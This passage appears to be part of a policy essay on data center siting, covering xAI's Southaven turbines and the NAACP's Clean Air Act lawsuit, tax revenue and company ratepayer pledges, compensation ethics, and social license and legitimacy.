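Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they hear that a trillion-dollar company is buying, and rivals can learn where it plans to expand. A company may also be comparing ten towns and not want to raise hopes in the nine it will reject. A mayor who refuses to sign a nondisclosure agreement may lose the project to the next county.

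They also have a case for speed. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, each day of delay costs the site about $9.5 million. A 60-day public notice period would therefore cost about $570 million if everything else were ready, but it usually isn't. A developer can order transformers, design the building and wait for its grid connection while residents read the plans, so giving notice often costs much less.

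Concerns about land prices and competitors justify less secrecy than officials often accept. The worry about land prices ends once the developer has a contract to buy the land. Fear of competitors might justify hiding the company's name for longer, but it doesn't justify hiding the site's peak water demand, its generators or its noise. A council could keep early talks confidential and still refuse to vote until the public has had that information for two months.

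### One hearing in Southaven

The two sets of turbines in Southaven went through very different procedures.

| | Temporary turbines | Permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None to the public before installation | Given as part of the permit process |
| Information | No permit application to read | An application with pollution modeling |
| Hearing | None | One, on February 17, 2026 |
| Reasons | A two-paragraph letter to the company | A permit and its supporting documents |
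| Appeal | A lawsuit in federal court | The permit board, then a state court |

According to the NAACP, an xAI executive told the state about the company's plans on July 25, 2025, the state declared the turbines exempt four days later, and installation had begun by August 1. Eighteen turbines were on site by the end of August. SELC says the first public sign of them came in November, when neighbors began complaining about noise.

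The permanent plant went through a fuller permitting process. The company applied in August 2025 and revised its application on January 14. Hundreds of people came to the three-hour hearing on February 17, and according to SELC, nobody spoke in favor. The state approved the permit three weeks later, on March 10.

The three weeks alone don't prove opponents' claim that the hearing couldn't change anything. State staff had been working on some version of the application for more than six months, and three weeks is enough time to read a few hundred comments, many of which probably made the same points. It is a short time to redo a pollution model, though, and the most important objection was that the modeling was wrong. The NAACP and two local groups argued in their April 9 appeal that the permit relied on faulty data that minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and from other facilities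 nearby. A better test of a hearing is whether the agency answered objections like that one in writing and changed anything as a result.

The appeal then went to the permit board, which in November upheld the permit it had already approved. A board can correct its own mistakes, but it isn't independent, so the first outsider to review the decision would be a state judge. By then the company would have spent a lot of money relying on the permit, and judges are usually reluctant to overturn technical findings.

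A similar case in Memphis ended without a ruling on the merits. Every commenter at a hearing in April 2025 opposed xAI's permit for 15 turbines, but the county health department approved it in July. The NAACP and another group appealed the permit and the department's position that temporary turbines didn't need one. SELC reports that the local air board met for seven hours in December and that several members voiced serious concerns about the department's decisions, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning no dispute was left to settle. A company can install temporary equipment and remove it before a board finishes reviewing it.

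### Reviews and appeals elsewhere

Minnesota lets a city study the environmental effects of developing a whole area before the city knows exactly what a developer will build there. This works better for a district of shops and apartments than for a data center, whose effects depend mostly on its cooling system and power supply. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued Pine Island and Faribault over such reviews, arguing that the reviews were too vague about what the cities were planning for. Google later confirmed that it was the company behind the Pine Island project.

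Residents who win such a case outright get only a better study. A judge can send an inadequate review back to the city, which can then redo it properly and approve the same campus. Better information can still help residents, though. Tucson's council rejected Project Blue's annexation after residents had seen the water figures, and the Cerrillos campaign began with a number in an environmental filing.

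In Lowell, Massachusetts, neighbors of the Markley Group's data center appealed a state air permit for its diesel generators. Starting such a case is fairly easy in Massachusetts, where any ten residents can together raise environmental damage in an agency proceeding. Winning is harder, because a hearing officer from the environmental agency that issued the permit hears the evidence, and the agency's commissioner makes the final decision before anyone can go to court. Residents who want to dispute an emissions model also need an expert who can build a better one, while the company already paid for its modeling to get the permit.

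### When a nation says no

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to consent than towns do, because many are nations whose treaties with the government are older than the local authorities that now approve projects. In December 2024, the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a huge data center project in Alberta. The site is in the territory of Treaty 8, which guarantees hunting, trapping and fishing rights. The next month, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote to Alberta's premier to object that the province was promoting the project without properly consulting the Nation.

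Canadian law gives the Nation a right to consultation. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their rights, and must sometimes change their plans, but that this duty does not give those peoples a veto. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further, calling on governments to consult "in order to obtain" a people's free and informed consent before approving projects on its land. Canada passed a law in 2021 to bring federal law into line with the declaration, but Alberta has no equivalent. People still disagree about whether the declaration creates a veto.

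A developer has little to consult about before it has a design, but by the time it has one, it has usually also chosen the site, lined up investors and won the government's support. The Nation can then influence only the details. Requiring consent doesn't always lead to refusal. The Woodland Cree First Nation, also in northern Alberta, is a partner in a planned data center. It could bargain over terms because the developers needed its agreement.

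### How the NAACP got to court

People harmed by pollution can bring a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act regardless of where they vote. An organization can sue on behalf of its members, and the NAACP named several who live close to the Southaven plant, some less than a mile away.

Congress limited citizen suits so that they would not replace government enforcement. For most violations of emission standards, the plaintiffs must give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. This gives the company time to comply and regulators time to file their own case, which blocks the citizens' suit if regulators pursue it diligently. The court can order the company to comply and impose fines, but the fines go to the US Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that the judge can direct to projects that benefit health or the environment.

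The maximum fine sounds large until one compares it with what a data center earns. One violation that lasts a year could cost

$$365 \times \$124{,}426 \approx \$45\ \text{million.}$$

The first 27 turbines could generate 495 MW. At the $10–12 million per megawatt per year that Thomas estimates for AI data centers, a site using that much power would earn about $5–6 billion a year, enough to cover the fine in about three days. The NAACP alleges several violations, so the total fine could be several times higher. A company in a hurry might still treat it as a cost of doing business, so an order to stop would be more effective.

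The NAACP sent its Southaven notice on February 13, 2026. After it sent one over the Memphis turbines the previous June, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines there, though a new grid connection may also have reduced the company's need for them. In Southaven, xAI instead added six turbines during the 60-day notice period. The NAACP sued on April 14, as soon as that period ended.

On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines during the case. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to the defendant, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Judge Debra Brown, of the federal district court in northern Mississippi, scheduled an evidentiary hearing for August 24. Before that date, the federal government asked Brown to end the case.

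### The government tries to end the case

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, had written a letter urging intervention to "protect these vital state and national interests" (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked Judge Brown to let the government join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, against the NAACP's wishes (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The department had at first left out the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, and corrected that in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

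The Clean Air Act lets the government "intervene as a matter of right at any time" in a citizen suit, and the department reads this to include the right to drop the case. It also argues that the Constitution requires that reading, because Article II gives the President the power to enforce federal law, which includes the power to leave a violation alone. It says a private group that collects fines for the Treasury over the President's objection would be using a power that belongs to the President.

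The department's comparison with the False Claims Act has a weakness. That law, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss their suits. Congress could have written the same power into the Clean Air Act but didn't. The Clean Air Act lets regulators block a citizen suit only by prosecuting the polluter themselves.

On September 18, without waiting for a ruling, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, arguing that the judge's silence amounted to a refusal. In an October 12 brief supporting the government, xAI told the court that US forces depended on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case.

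### What Judge Brown decided

Brown ruled on the government's motion on October 19, and the NAACP's lawyers announced the ruling the next day. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains that Brown let the EPA's administrator join the case but held that the Clean Air Act does not let the government dismiss the case on its own. Brown also held that the September appeal was premature. Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes Brown as writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law "for whatever reason".

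Brown had given the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. The government used the pleading to bring a claim against the NAACP. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the government asks the court to declare that it has a right to dismiss the NAACP's suit and that the suit cannot go on over its objection. Brown had rejected much the same argument four days earlier.

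On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. xAI had argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that the turbines were mobile and so exempt, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown agreed Mississippi's regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that this view did not bind the court. On the constitutional argument, Brown reasoned that citizens who sue in their own names over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Brown also rejected a related argument that Congress may not delegate government power to private parties.

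| Question | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Can the NAACP bring this suit under the Clean Air Act? | Yes |
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan? | No |
| Are citizen suits constitutional? | Yes, in Brown's ruling |
| Can the government join the case? | Yes |
| Can it end the case on its own? | No, but its claim against the NAACP raises the question again |
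| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | Undecided |
| Will xAI have to pay fines or stop the turbines? | Undecided |

The ruling on mobile sources hurts xAI because it removes the company's main explanation for having no permit. The NAACP still has to prove that xAI broke the law, including that the turbines could emit enough to need the permits they allegedly lacked. The permit for the permanent plant won't settle the matter, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse building without one. According to Lin, the state still maintains that the temporary turbines comply with its regulations.

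If xAI loses, its reliance on the state's letter could greatly affect the size of the fine. Under the Clean Air Act, judges must consider a violator's good faith, which helps xAI, and also the money it gained by not complying, which doesn't. The company is shutting down the temporary turbines under its agreement with the state, so an order to stop them may have little effect by the time Brown rules. The court could still impose fines for past violations. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that fines paid to the Treasury can help plaintiffs by deterring future violations, and that a polluter can't easily escape a case by stopping after someone sues.

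The case may well return to the Fifth Circuit, where the outcome is hard to predict. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight of that court's judges signed an opinion that raised the worry about the President's enforcement power, while seven found no constitutional problem. The seven relied partly on the government's support for the citizen suit against ExxonMobil, but the government opposes the one in Southaven. Most major federal environmental laws have similar provisions, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out, so a ruling for the government would also affect people living near refineries and landfills.

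### Does national security override the neighbors' claim?

The U.S. Department of Justice argues in court that if it has the right to dismiss a case, the judge should not review its reasons for doing so. The same argument would apply to a data center that only generated advertisements. But the government also gives reasons, and many people who have never read the Clean Air Act find them persuasive. Together, these reasons form an argument with four premises.

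1. AI is vital to national defense.
2. This site is vital to the AI that the military uses.
3. Enforcing the Clean Air Act would disable the site.
4. The national need outweighs the local claim.

The evidence for the first premise comes from Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, who declared that Grok had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. This is good evidence that the military uses AI heavily, but weaker evidence about whether it would have been much worse off without AI, since the number of strikes measures speed rather than results. Still, few people would dispute that AI has become important to defense, and the premise is probably the strongest of the four.

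The second is weaker. Stanley describes Grok as one of four leading models suitable for national security work and one of three suitable for the most critical operations on classified networks. The military would therefore still have other models if it lost Grok. But Stanley says that Grok has features no other model offers, and the government has good reason not to depend on one or two suppliers. The bigger weakness is the link between Grok and Southaven. The department says that the turbines "help power Grok", but not how much of the military's use depends on them. A data center can train new models, serve ordinary customers and run military software all at once, and the company could give priority to military work if power ran short. Stanley's warning also covers "reserve" computing capacity and future upgrades, and losing those would do less immediate harm than losing a system that soldiers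 are using today.

As for the third premise, the NAACP asks the court to stop the turbines until the company has permits and pollution controls. In May 2026 this would have been a serious threat, because the permanent turbines were not ready and a sudden order could have cut the data center's power for months. But a judge can tailor an injunction. Brown could set a deadline for installing selective catalytic reduction, let the cleanest turbines run, or impose fines and leave the power on. By December the company was switching off most of the turbines as grid power arrived, so the claim that the data center can't manage without them is getting weaker.

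A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction must weigh the public interest, which also includes national security. The leading decision on this, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), is about the Navy. Environmental groups had won limits on sonar training to protect whales, and the Supreme Court lifted the limits still in dispute because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm. The government could make the same kind of argument about Grok and might win. But it would have to present evidence that the NAACP could question, which it could have avoided if the case had been dismissed.

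Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* quotes Laura Thoms, one of the group's directors, who calls the security argument "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" from pollution law. That is too dismissive, because the military's reliance on Grok seems real and it is reasonable to worry about private plaintiffs closing down something the whole country needs. Congress shared that worry, so the Clean Air Act lets the President exempt the government's own pollution sources, for up to a year at a time, when this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The President can also exempt private plants from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years, if national security requires it and the technology to comply isn't available. Neither power excuses a private company from getting a construction permit.

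The fourth premise could be true and still not justify what happened in Southaven. If the country does need these turbines, that might justify running them before the permit is ready. It wouldn't explain why the company couldn't put pollution controls on all of them when it already had them on some, or why people in southern Memphis should bear the harm from turbines that help defend everyone else. When the government takes a farmer's field for a military base, it has to pay for the field, however urgent the need. So far nobody has offered to compensate the people downwind of the turbines, though a national emergency is a reason for the whole nation to do so.

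## Compensation through taxes, jobs and company pledges

When neighbors object to a data center, companies and officials often point to the taxes and wages it pays and, since early 2026, to promises to cover the cost of its electricity. Whether those payments make an unequal burden fair depends on their size and on whether they reach the people who bear it.

### Tax revenue in Loudoun County

Data centers paid Loudoun County, Virginia, about $733 million in property taxes in 2024, or about $5,000 for each of its roughly 150,000 households. The county taxes the buildings and, at a much higher rate, the computers inside them. According to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), data centers account for 45% of all local taxes and 69% of the growth in tax revenue.

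Data centers have held tax bills down in Loudoun County, but they haven't made them fall for everyone. The county's property tax rate fell from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News. At the lower rate, the tax on a $700,000 house is $2,380 less a year. But a county can collect the same amount at a lower rate when house prices rise, so data centers don't account for the whole cut. If that house was worth $450,000 in 2016, its owner paid about $5,150 then and $5,635 in 2025. Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill was due to rise again in 2026, by about $141. Drivers got a clearer benefit, because the county cut its vehicle tax from $4.15 to $3.09 per $100, which saves the owner of a $30,000 car $318 a year.

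A county that gets nearly half its taxes from one industry could be in trouble if that industry stops growing. Loudoun reduces this risk by spending some of the data center money on construction it would otherwise borrow for. Louisa County, also in Virginia, cut its personal property tax rate by 15%. Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* quotes a supervisor who preferred this to a rebate because a lower rate lasts until the board raises it. The lower rate is better for residents, but it makes the county more dependent on data center revenue.

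Most places can expect less revenue from data centers than Loudoun gets. In Virginia's established data center markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from under 1% to 31%, according to News-Press NOW's summary of JLARC's 2024 audit.

### Jobs and tax exemptions

A typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). Up to 1,500 people can work on building one. The industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, but George Mason University's *STEP Brief 05 Data Centers* (2026) notes that roughly four-fifths of them are temporary construction jobs.

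Quincy, a farm town in Washington State, may be the industry's best example of a town that benefited from data centers. Microsoft has built more than twenty in the area since 2008. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the town's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and that the county's property tax revenue tripled over two decades. Poverty fell by only about a quarter nationally in the same decade, so something local probably helped Quincy. Hundreds of well-paid technicians are a plausible part of the explanation, but a town with one data center shouldn't expect the same gains.

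States often give up tax revenue to attract these jobs. Virginia charges no sales tax on data centers' servers and other equipment if the company meets certain conditions, usually investing $150 million and creating 50 jobs (Axios' *Watchdog*, 2025). The exemption cost $2.7 billion from fiscal 2015 to 2024, including $1 billion in 2024, and made up 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives (JoJack, *JLARC*, 2025). A cost of $1 billion a year is about $67,000 for each of the roughly 15,000 jobs that aren't temporary construction. That overstates the cost per job, since the exemption also attracts construction work and some data centers wouldn't have come without it. Still, JLARC estimated that the state recovers about 48 cents in revenue for every dollar it gives up.

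Virginia gives up sales tax revenue by exempting data centers, while the counties that host them collect property tax from them. A family in a poor part of southwestern Virginia therefore helps pay for an incentive that lowers taxes in wealthy Loudoun County. The state's school funding formula offsets some of this by giving richer counties less, and in July 2026 the state began taxing data centers' electricity.

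Pennsylvania's governor wants to use a tax exemption as leverage by granting it only to companies that meet certain standards, including paying for the new power plants they need. The exemption could reduce tax revenue by more than $517 million a year by fiscal 2030–31, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026), so companies would lose substantial savings without it.

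### Where the money goes

The average Loudoun household gains far more through the county budget than it loses in health costs from the exhaust of data centers' diesel generators. Montgomery County, Maryland, gets none of Loudoun's tax revenue, though Han and colleagues found a higher health cost per household there.

Data centers' electricity costs spread much farther than their tax revenue. They add as much as about $130 per person a year to bills in the PJM region, based on a total in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs 2026, Union of Concerned Scientists). Businesses pay some of that directly. Most people in the region live in counties that get little or no tax revenue from data centers.

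Even within Loudoun, the money goes into a general budget, so a family that can hear the fans gets the same schools and tax rate as everyone else. Governments can do better by directing money to the people who live nearby. Memphis decided to spend a quarter of the city property tax that xAI pays on neighborhoods within five miles of the company's first data center. A developer can also guarantee property values by paying the difference if a neighbor's house sells for less than it would have without the project. Some landfill operators have signed guarantees like this.

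### Community benefits agreements

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises specific benefits, and residents' groups promise to support the project or at least not to fight it. The best-known early example, from 2001, covered a district around the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles. A coalition of more than 30 groups won goals for local hiring and wages, some affordable housing and $1 million for parks. Because the groups had signed the contract, they could sue the developer if it broke its promises.

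In Saline Township, Michigan, the local government made the deal instead. In September 2025, the township board voted against rezoning farmland for the developer Related Digital's proposed campus, which is now part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land, and the township settled in October. Under the settlement, the developer pays about $14 million: $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. The developer also agreed to noise limits and closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water.

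A court approved the settlement, so the township can ask a judge to enforce it. A resident kept awake by the fans was not a party and would normally have to persuade the township to act. The $14 million price also looks low. The campus is planned for about 1.4 GW, and at Thomas's low estimate of $10 million in revenue per megawatt per year, it would take in that much in about nine hours. Property taxes will add to the $14 million. But the board had voted no and reversed itself only after a lawsuit it might have lost, so the settlement is weak evidence that residents thought the price was fair.

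### What AI companies have promised

In a plan published on January 13, 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centers cost, because it considers asking the public to pay "both unfair and politically unrealistic". It also promised to replenish more water than it withdraws and not to ask towns for lower property tax rates. The plan doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions, noise or generator exhaust.

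OpenAI followed a week later with *Stargate Community* (2026), which promises a separate plan for each site and commits the company to "paying our own way on energy". In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners are paying for all of the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate and will spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water projects. In Michigan, the campus will use the utility's existing power supply plus a new battery that the project pays for. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans were unclear.

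Anthropic went further in February, promising in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to work on bringing new power plants online. Until those plants are running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". These promises cover data centers that Anthropic develops with partners. It is only "exploring" what to do about computing it leases in existing data centers, so the value of the promises depends on how much of its computing it leases.

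Price effects can cost more than everything else a data center pays for capacity. Suppose a new 1,000 MW data center joins a region where other customers need 100,000 MW, and raises the price of capacity from $320 to $325 per megawatt per day. The data center's own bill is

$$1{,}000 \times \$325 \times 365 \approx \$119\ \text{million a year,}$$

while everyone else's bills rise by

$$100{,}000 \times \$5 \times 365 \approx \$183\ \text{million a year.}$$

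A company that pays its own way in the usual sense pays the $119 million but none of the $183 million. The energy economist Severin Borenstein makes this point in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), but adds that making a buyer compensate others for higher prices would be unusual. Nobody asks natural gas exporters to repay Americans whose gas bills go up. That is a fair objection to treating higher prices as a debt, though gas exporters haven't promised that household bills won't rise.

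On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power supply, to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and to pay for power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it. They also promised local jobs and help for the grid in emergencies. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) describes this as a guarantee that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. Neither document sets a penalty or explains how to measure an increase.

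The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* website now lists more than 300 organizations as signatories. Anthropic is not among them. The 23 governors who signed promised to act "to the greatest extent possible", which leaves them wide discretion.

| Pledge | Power and grid costs | Higher market prices | Exhaust and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Covered where it owns the data center | Will help add supply, but no promise to repay customers | Not mentioned |
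| OpenAI | Covered, by methods that vary | Will add supply or cut use at some sites | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | All connection upgrades | Covered, except at leased sites | Not mentioned |
| White House | Covered | A general promise, with no way to repay customers | Not mentioned |

The White House pledge could even increase pollution near data centers. It calls for new power supply, and a company can meet that commitment with a gas plant that has no SCR. The turbines xAI was running in Southaven when it signed the pledge are the kind of new supply it calls for. The pledge also asks companies to offer their backup generators when power is scarce, which protects other customers from blackouts but usually means burning diesel near homes.

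### Are the companies keeping their promises?

None of these pledges binds a company by itself. A promise becomes enforceable when it enters a utility contract or a large-load tariff that state regulators approve, as with the special rate in Wisconsin. Klaus and MacCarthy call the pledge and the state tariffs a viable framework, but find that only parts of the pledge have become law, and only in some states. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which it discloses.)

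There is little evidence that companies are complying with the pledge. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* found that the White House took credit for several deals that companies had signed before the pledge existed. One was between Google and the Michigan utility DTE, which forecasts $1.7 billion in benefits for customers over 20 years. DTE promised not to request another rate increase until at least 2028 if two data centers open, but it had already requested a $500 million increase in 2026.

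By late July that year, American utilities had asked for $18.6 billion in rate increases. These requests don't prove that anyone broke the pledge, because utilities also have to replace old lines and protect them from storms. This mix of reasons makes compliance hard to check, especially for regional grid upgrades. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) explains that regional upgrades are harder to trace to one data center than local ones.

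In Louisiana, Entergy says its deals with Meta will save other customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. But a consultant to the state's utility regulator said that an old gas plant Entergy wants to buy in Texas would mainly serve Meta and raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta deny this, and the regulator has to decide whether to approve the purchase.

Lawmakers could settle some of these questions, but some companies seem to prefer that they don't. In *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026), Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, said that companies that signed the pledge were opposing a state bill to make them deliver on it. The U.S. House passed a ratepayer bill on September 16, 2026, but analysts thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes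 ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The version that left committee would only have required state regulators to consider making data centers pay.

### The argument for paying communities to say yes

If a payment leaves both the developer and the host community better off by their own judgment, it seems wrong to stop them. Suppose a site is worth $50 million a year more to a developer than its next-best option, and the noise and lost land cost the town's residents $10 million a year. If the developer pays the town $30 million a year, each side gains $20 million a year. An outsider who blocked the deal to protect the town would leave it $20 million a year worse off.

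This argument is strong when the town knows what it is accepting, and explains why a poor town may reasonably want a data center that a rich one refuses. But a town that can't afford to repair its school might accept $12 million for the same noise. It would still be better off, but the developer would get nearly all the gain. The philosopher Debra Satz argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) that a market is suspect when one side is very vulnerable or poorly informed, or when the trade can do extreme harm. A council that has signed a secrecy agreement and has no engineer of its own is poorly informed, even in a rich town. States could deal with much of this without banning such deals, by setting a minimum payment and making developers pay for independent advice.

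Harm to outsiders is a bigger problem. Suppose the plant's exhaust also does $45 million of damage in the next state. The developer and the town still gain $40 million between them, so they sign, but the deal causes a net loss of $5 million. Raising the payment to the town doesn't help, because the people downwind aren't party to the deal. Southaven's permanent plant fits this example better than most data centers do.

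Some people also object that certain rights shouldn't be for sale. An adult may accept noise in exchange for money, as people do when they take a lower rent on a busy street, but a council that accepts compensation for dirtier air is also deciding for a child with asthma who gets no say. Few people think a majority may accept payment for harm to a minority's health, even if it may outvote them on where to build a road.

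Payment suits some harms much better than others. People who hear a fan can decide how much money they would accept to live with it, and anyone who hates it can move if the payment is large enough. Nobody can compensate the right people for deaths from fine particles, because nobody knows which deaths the particles caused. For exhaust, it is better to prevent the harm wherever prevention costs less than the damage and then tax the remaining pollution, and companies should not use compensation to avoid installing SCR.

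### Swiss villagers and nuclear waste

Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a burden, although economists usually assume the opposite. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this assumption in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the government was considering for a nuclear waste repository. When they surveyed about 300 residents, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. They then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from $2,175 to $6,525 in different versions of the question. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the researchers offered more to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

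Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who published the results in the *American Economic Review* in 1997, concluded that money had crowded out civic duty. Many residents had been willing to accept the repository because Switzerland needed one somewhere, and a payment made accepting it a sale instead of a sacrifice for the country. Few respondents said that a larger payment meant a larger risk, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that people took the money as a sign of danger.

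The survey is famous partly because the drop was so large, but it has limits. Its questions were hypothetical, and asking the same people twice may have encouraged some to show that they couldn't be bought. Later votes also complicate its findings. In 1994, with a real compensation package on offer, a town meeting in Wolfenschiessen voted for the repository, but voters in the surrounding canton blocked the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

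Later research suggests that the effect depends on the facility. In a US survey published in 2001, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther found that benefits could raise support for a prison or a landfill but did much less for a nuclear waste repository, and that safety measures also mattered. A data center without its own power plant is probably closer to the prison or landfill, since people find it unpleasant but don't usually fear a disaster.

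Payments for data centers may also crowd out less civic duty, since few Americans feel a duty to host a private company's servers. The Swiss villagers were considering a public facility for waste from electricity that the whole country used. Many Americans would probably find it stranger if a company offered nothing. The money can still look like a bribe if residents receive it before they get answers about noise and exhaust. That risk is greater when officials call the project a patriotic necessity, as the government has done in Southaven. President Trump made a simpler argument in July 2026, when he urged governors and executives to win over their communities: "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it."

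## Social license, legitimacy and the evidence of opposition

Mining companies sought their neighbors' support long before data center developers did. They call it a social license, meaning continuing acceptance of a project by the people it affects. In 1996, waste from a copper mine poured into a river on the Philippine island of Marinduque. The next year Jim Cooney, an executive at Placer Dome, the Canadian company that owned about 40% of the mine, told World Bank officials that a mine needs a social license as well as a legal one. Without a social license, a company with every permit can still lose years to roadblocks and lawsuits.

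In 2011 the consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier described four levels of social license. At the lowest, people withhold or withdraw the license and try to stop the project. At the second, acceptance, they tolerate it. At the third they approve of it, and at the fourth they treat its success as their own. People move from opposition to acceptance when they think the company plays by the rules, to approval when they find that it keeps its word, and to the top level when they trust it fully. On this account, xAI loses approval because its wastewater plant in Memphis is unfinished, even if all its permits are in order.

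In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) measured what leads people to accept a mine. They followed an Australian mining region over time and used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates whether one attitude affects another through a third. People who described their dealings with company staff as good and fair, and who saw less strain on local infrastructure, trusted the company more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to accept the mine.

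The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since someone who already likes the mine may remember the same meeting as fairer. Its findings also apply only partly to data centers. Many residents of a mining region know someone who works at the mine, but a data center employs few people, and residents often don't learn which company is behind a proposal until late in the process, so they may have no dealings with company staff to judge.

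John Owen and Deanna Kemp made a more basic criticism in *Social licence and mining* (2013), arguing that the term reflects the industry's interest in reducing opposition more than any commitment to what communities want. Nobody issues a social license, no document lists its terms, and residents have no procedure for revoking it. The company therefore decides whether it has one, and can easily count a lack of protest as consent. People may be quiet because they approve, because they have given up, or because nobody told them about the project. Southaven had few protests when the first turbines arrived in August 2025, but hardly anyone knew the turbines were there. Parsons, Lacey and Moffat (2014), in *Maintaining legitimacy of a contested practice*, interviewed 16 managers in the Australian minerals industry about how the license relates to legitimacy, approval and consent, any one of which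 a company can have without the others.

### Legitimacy in two senses

Unlike social license, legitimacy concerns an authority's right to decide. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if people believe it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber argued that rulers last longer when people obey from belief and not only from fear or self-interest. He also argued that this belief can rest on tradition, a leader's personal qualities or legal rules. A zoning board relies almost entirely on legal rules.

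Mark Suchman's much-cited 1995 article on organizations defines legitimacy broadly, as a general perception that an organization's actions are desirable or proper. This definition also covers companies and overlaps with social license. Suchman also distinguishes support based on self-interest from support based on moral approval. For example, a town that backs its council out of self-interest, because data centers keep taxes low, may stop when the revenue falls.

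The psychologist Tom Tyler studied where such beliefs come from. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly tended to see those authorities as legitimate, even when the outcome went against them.

In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate only if it actually has the right to decide. David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber's approach makes legitimacy a matter of what people believe, so rulers could gain it through good public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate when rulers follow the rules, when beliefs they share with the ruled can justify those rules, and when people show their consent through actions such as voting. The philosopher Allen Buchanan sets a more demanding standard in *Political Legitimacy and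 Democracy* (2002). He argues that a legitimate authority must do a credible job of protecting the basic rights of everyone under its power, by means that respect those rights, and must be democratic where possible.

Buchanan's test is hard to apply to Southaven because it is unclear whether people in Memphis are under the power of Mississippi's regulators. But it would be odd if those regulators owed less to people who cannot vote in Mississippi.

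### A popular project and a fair refusal to please

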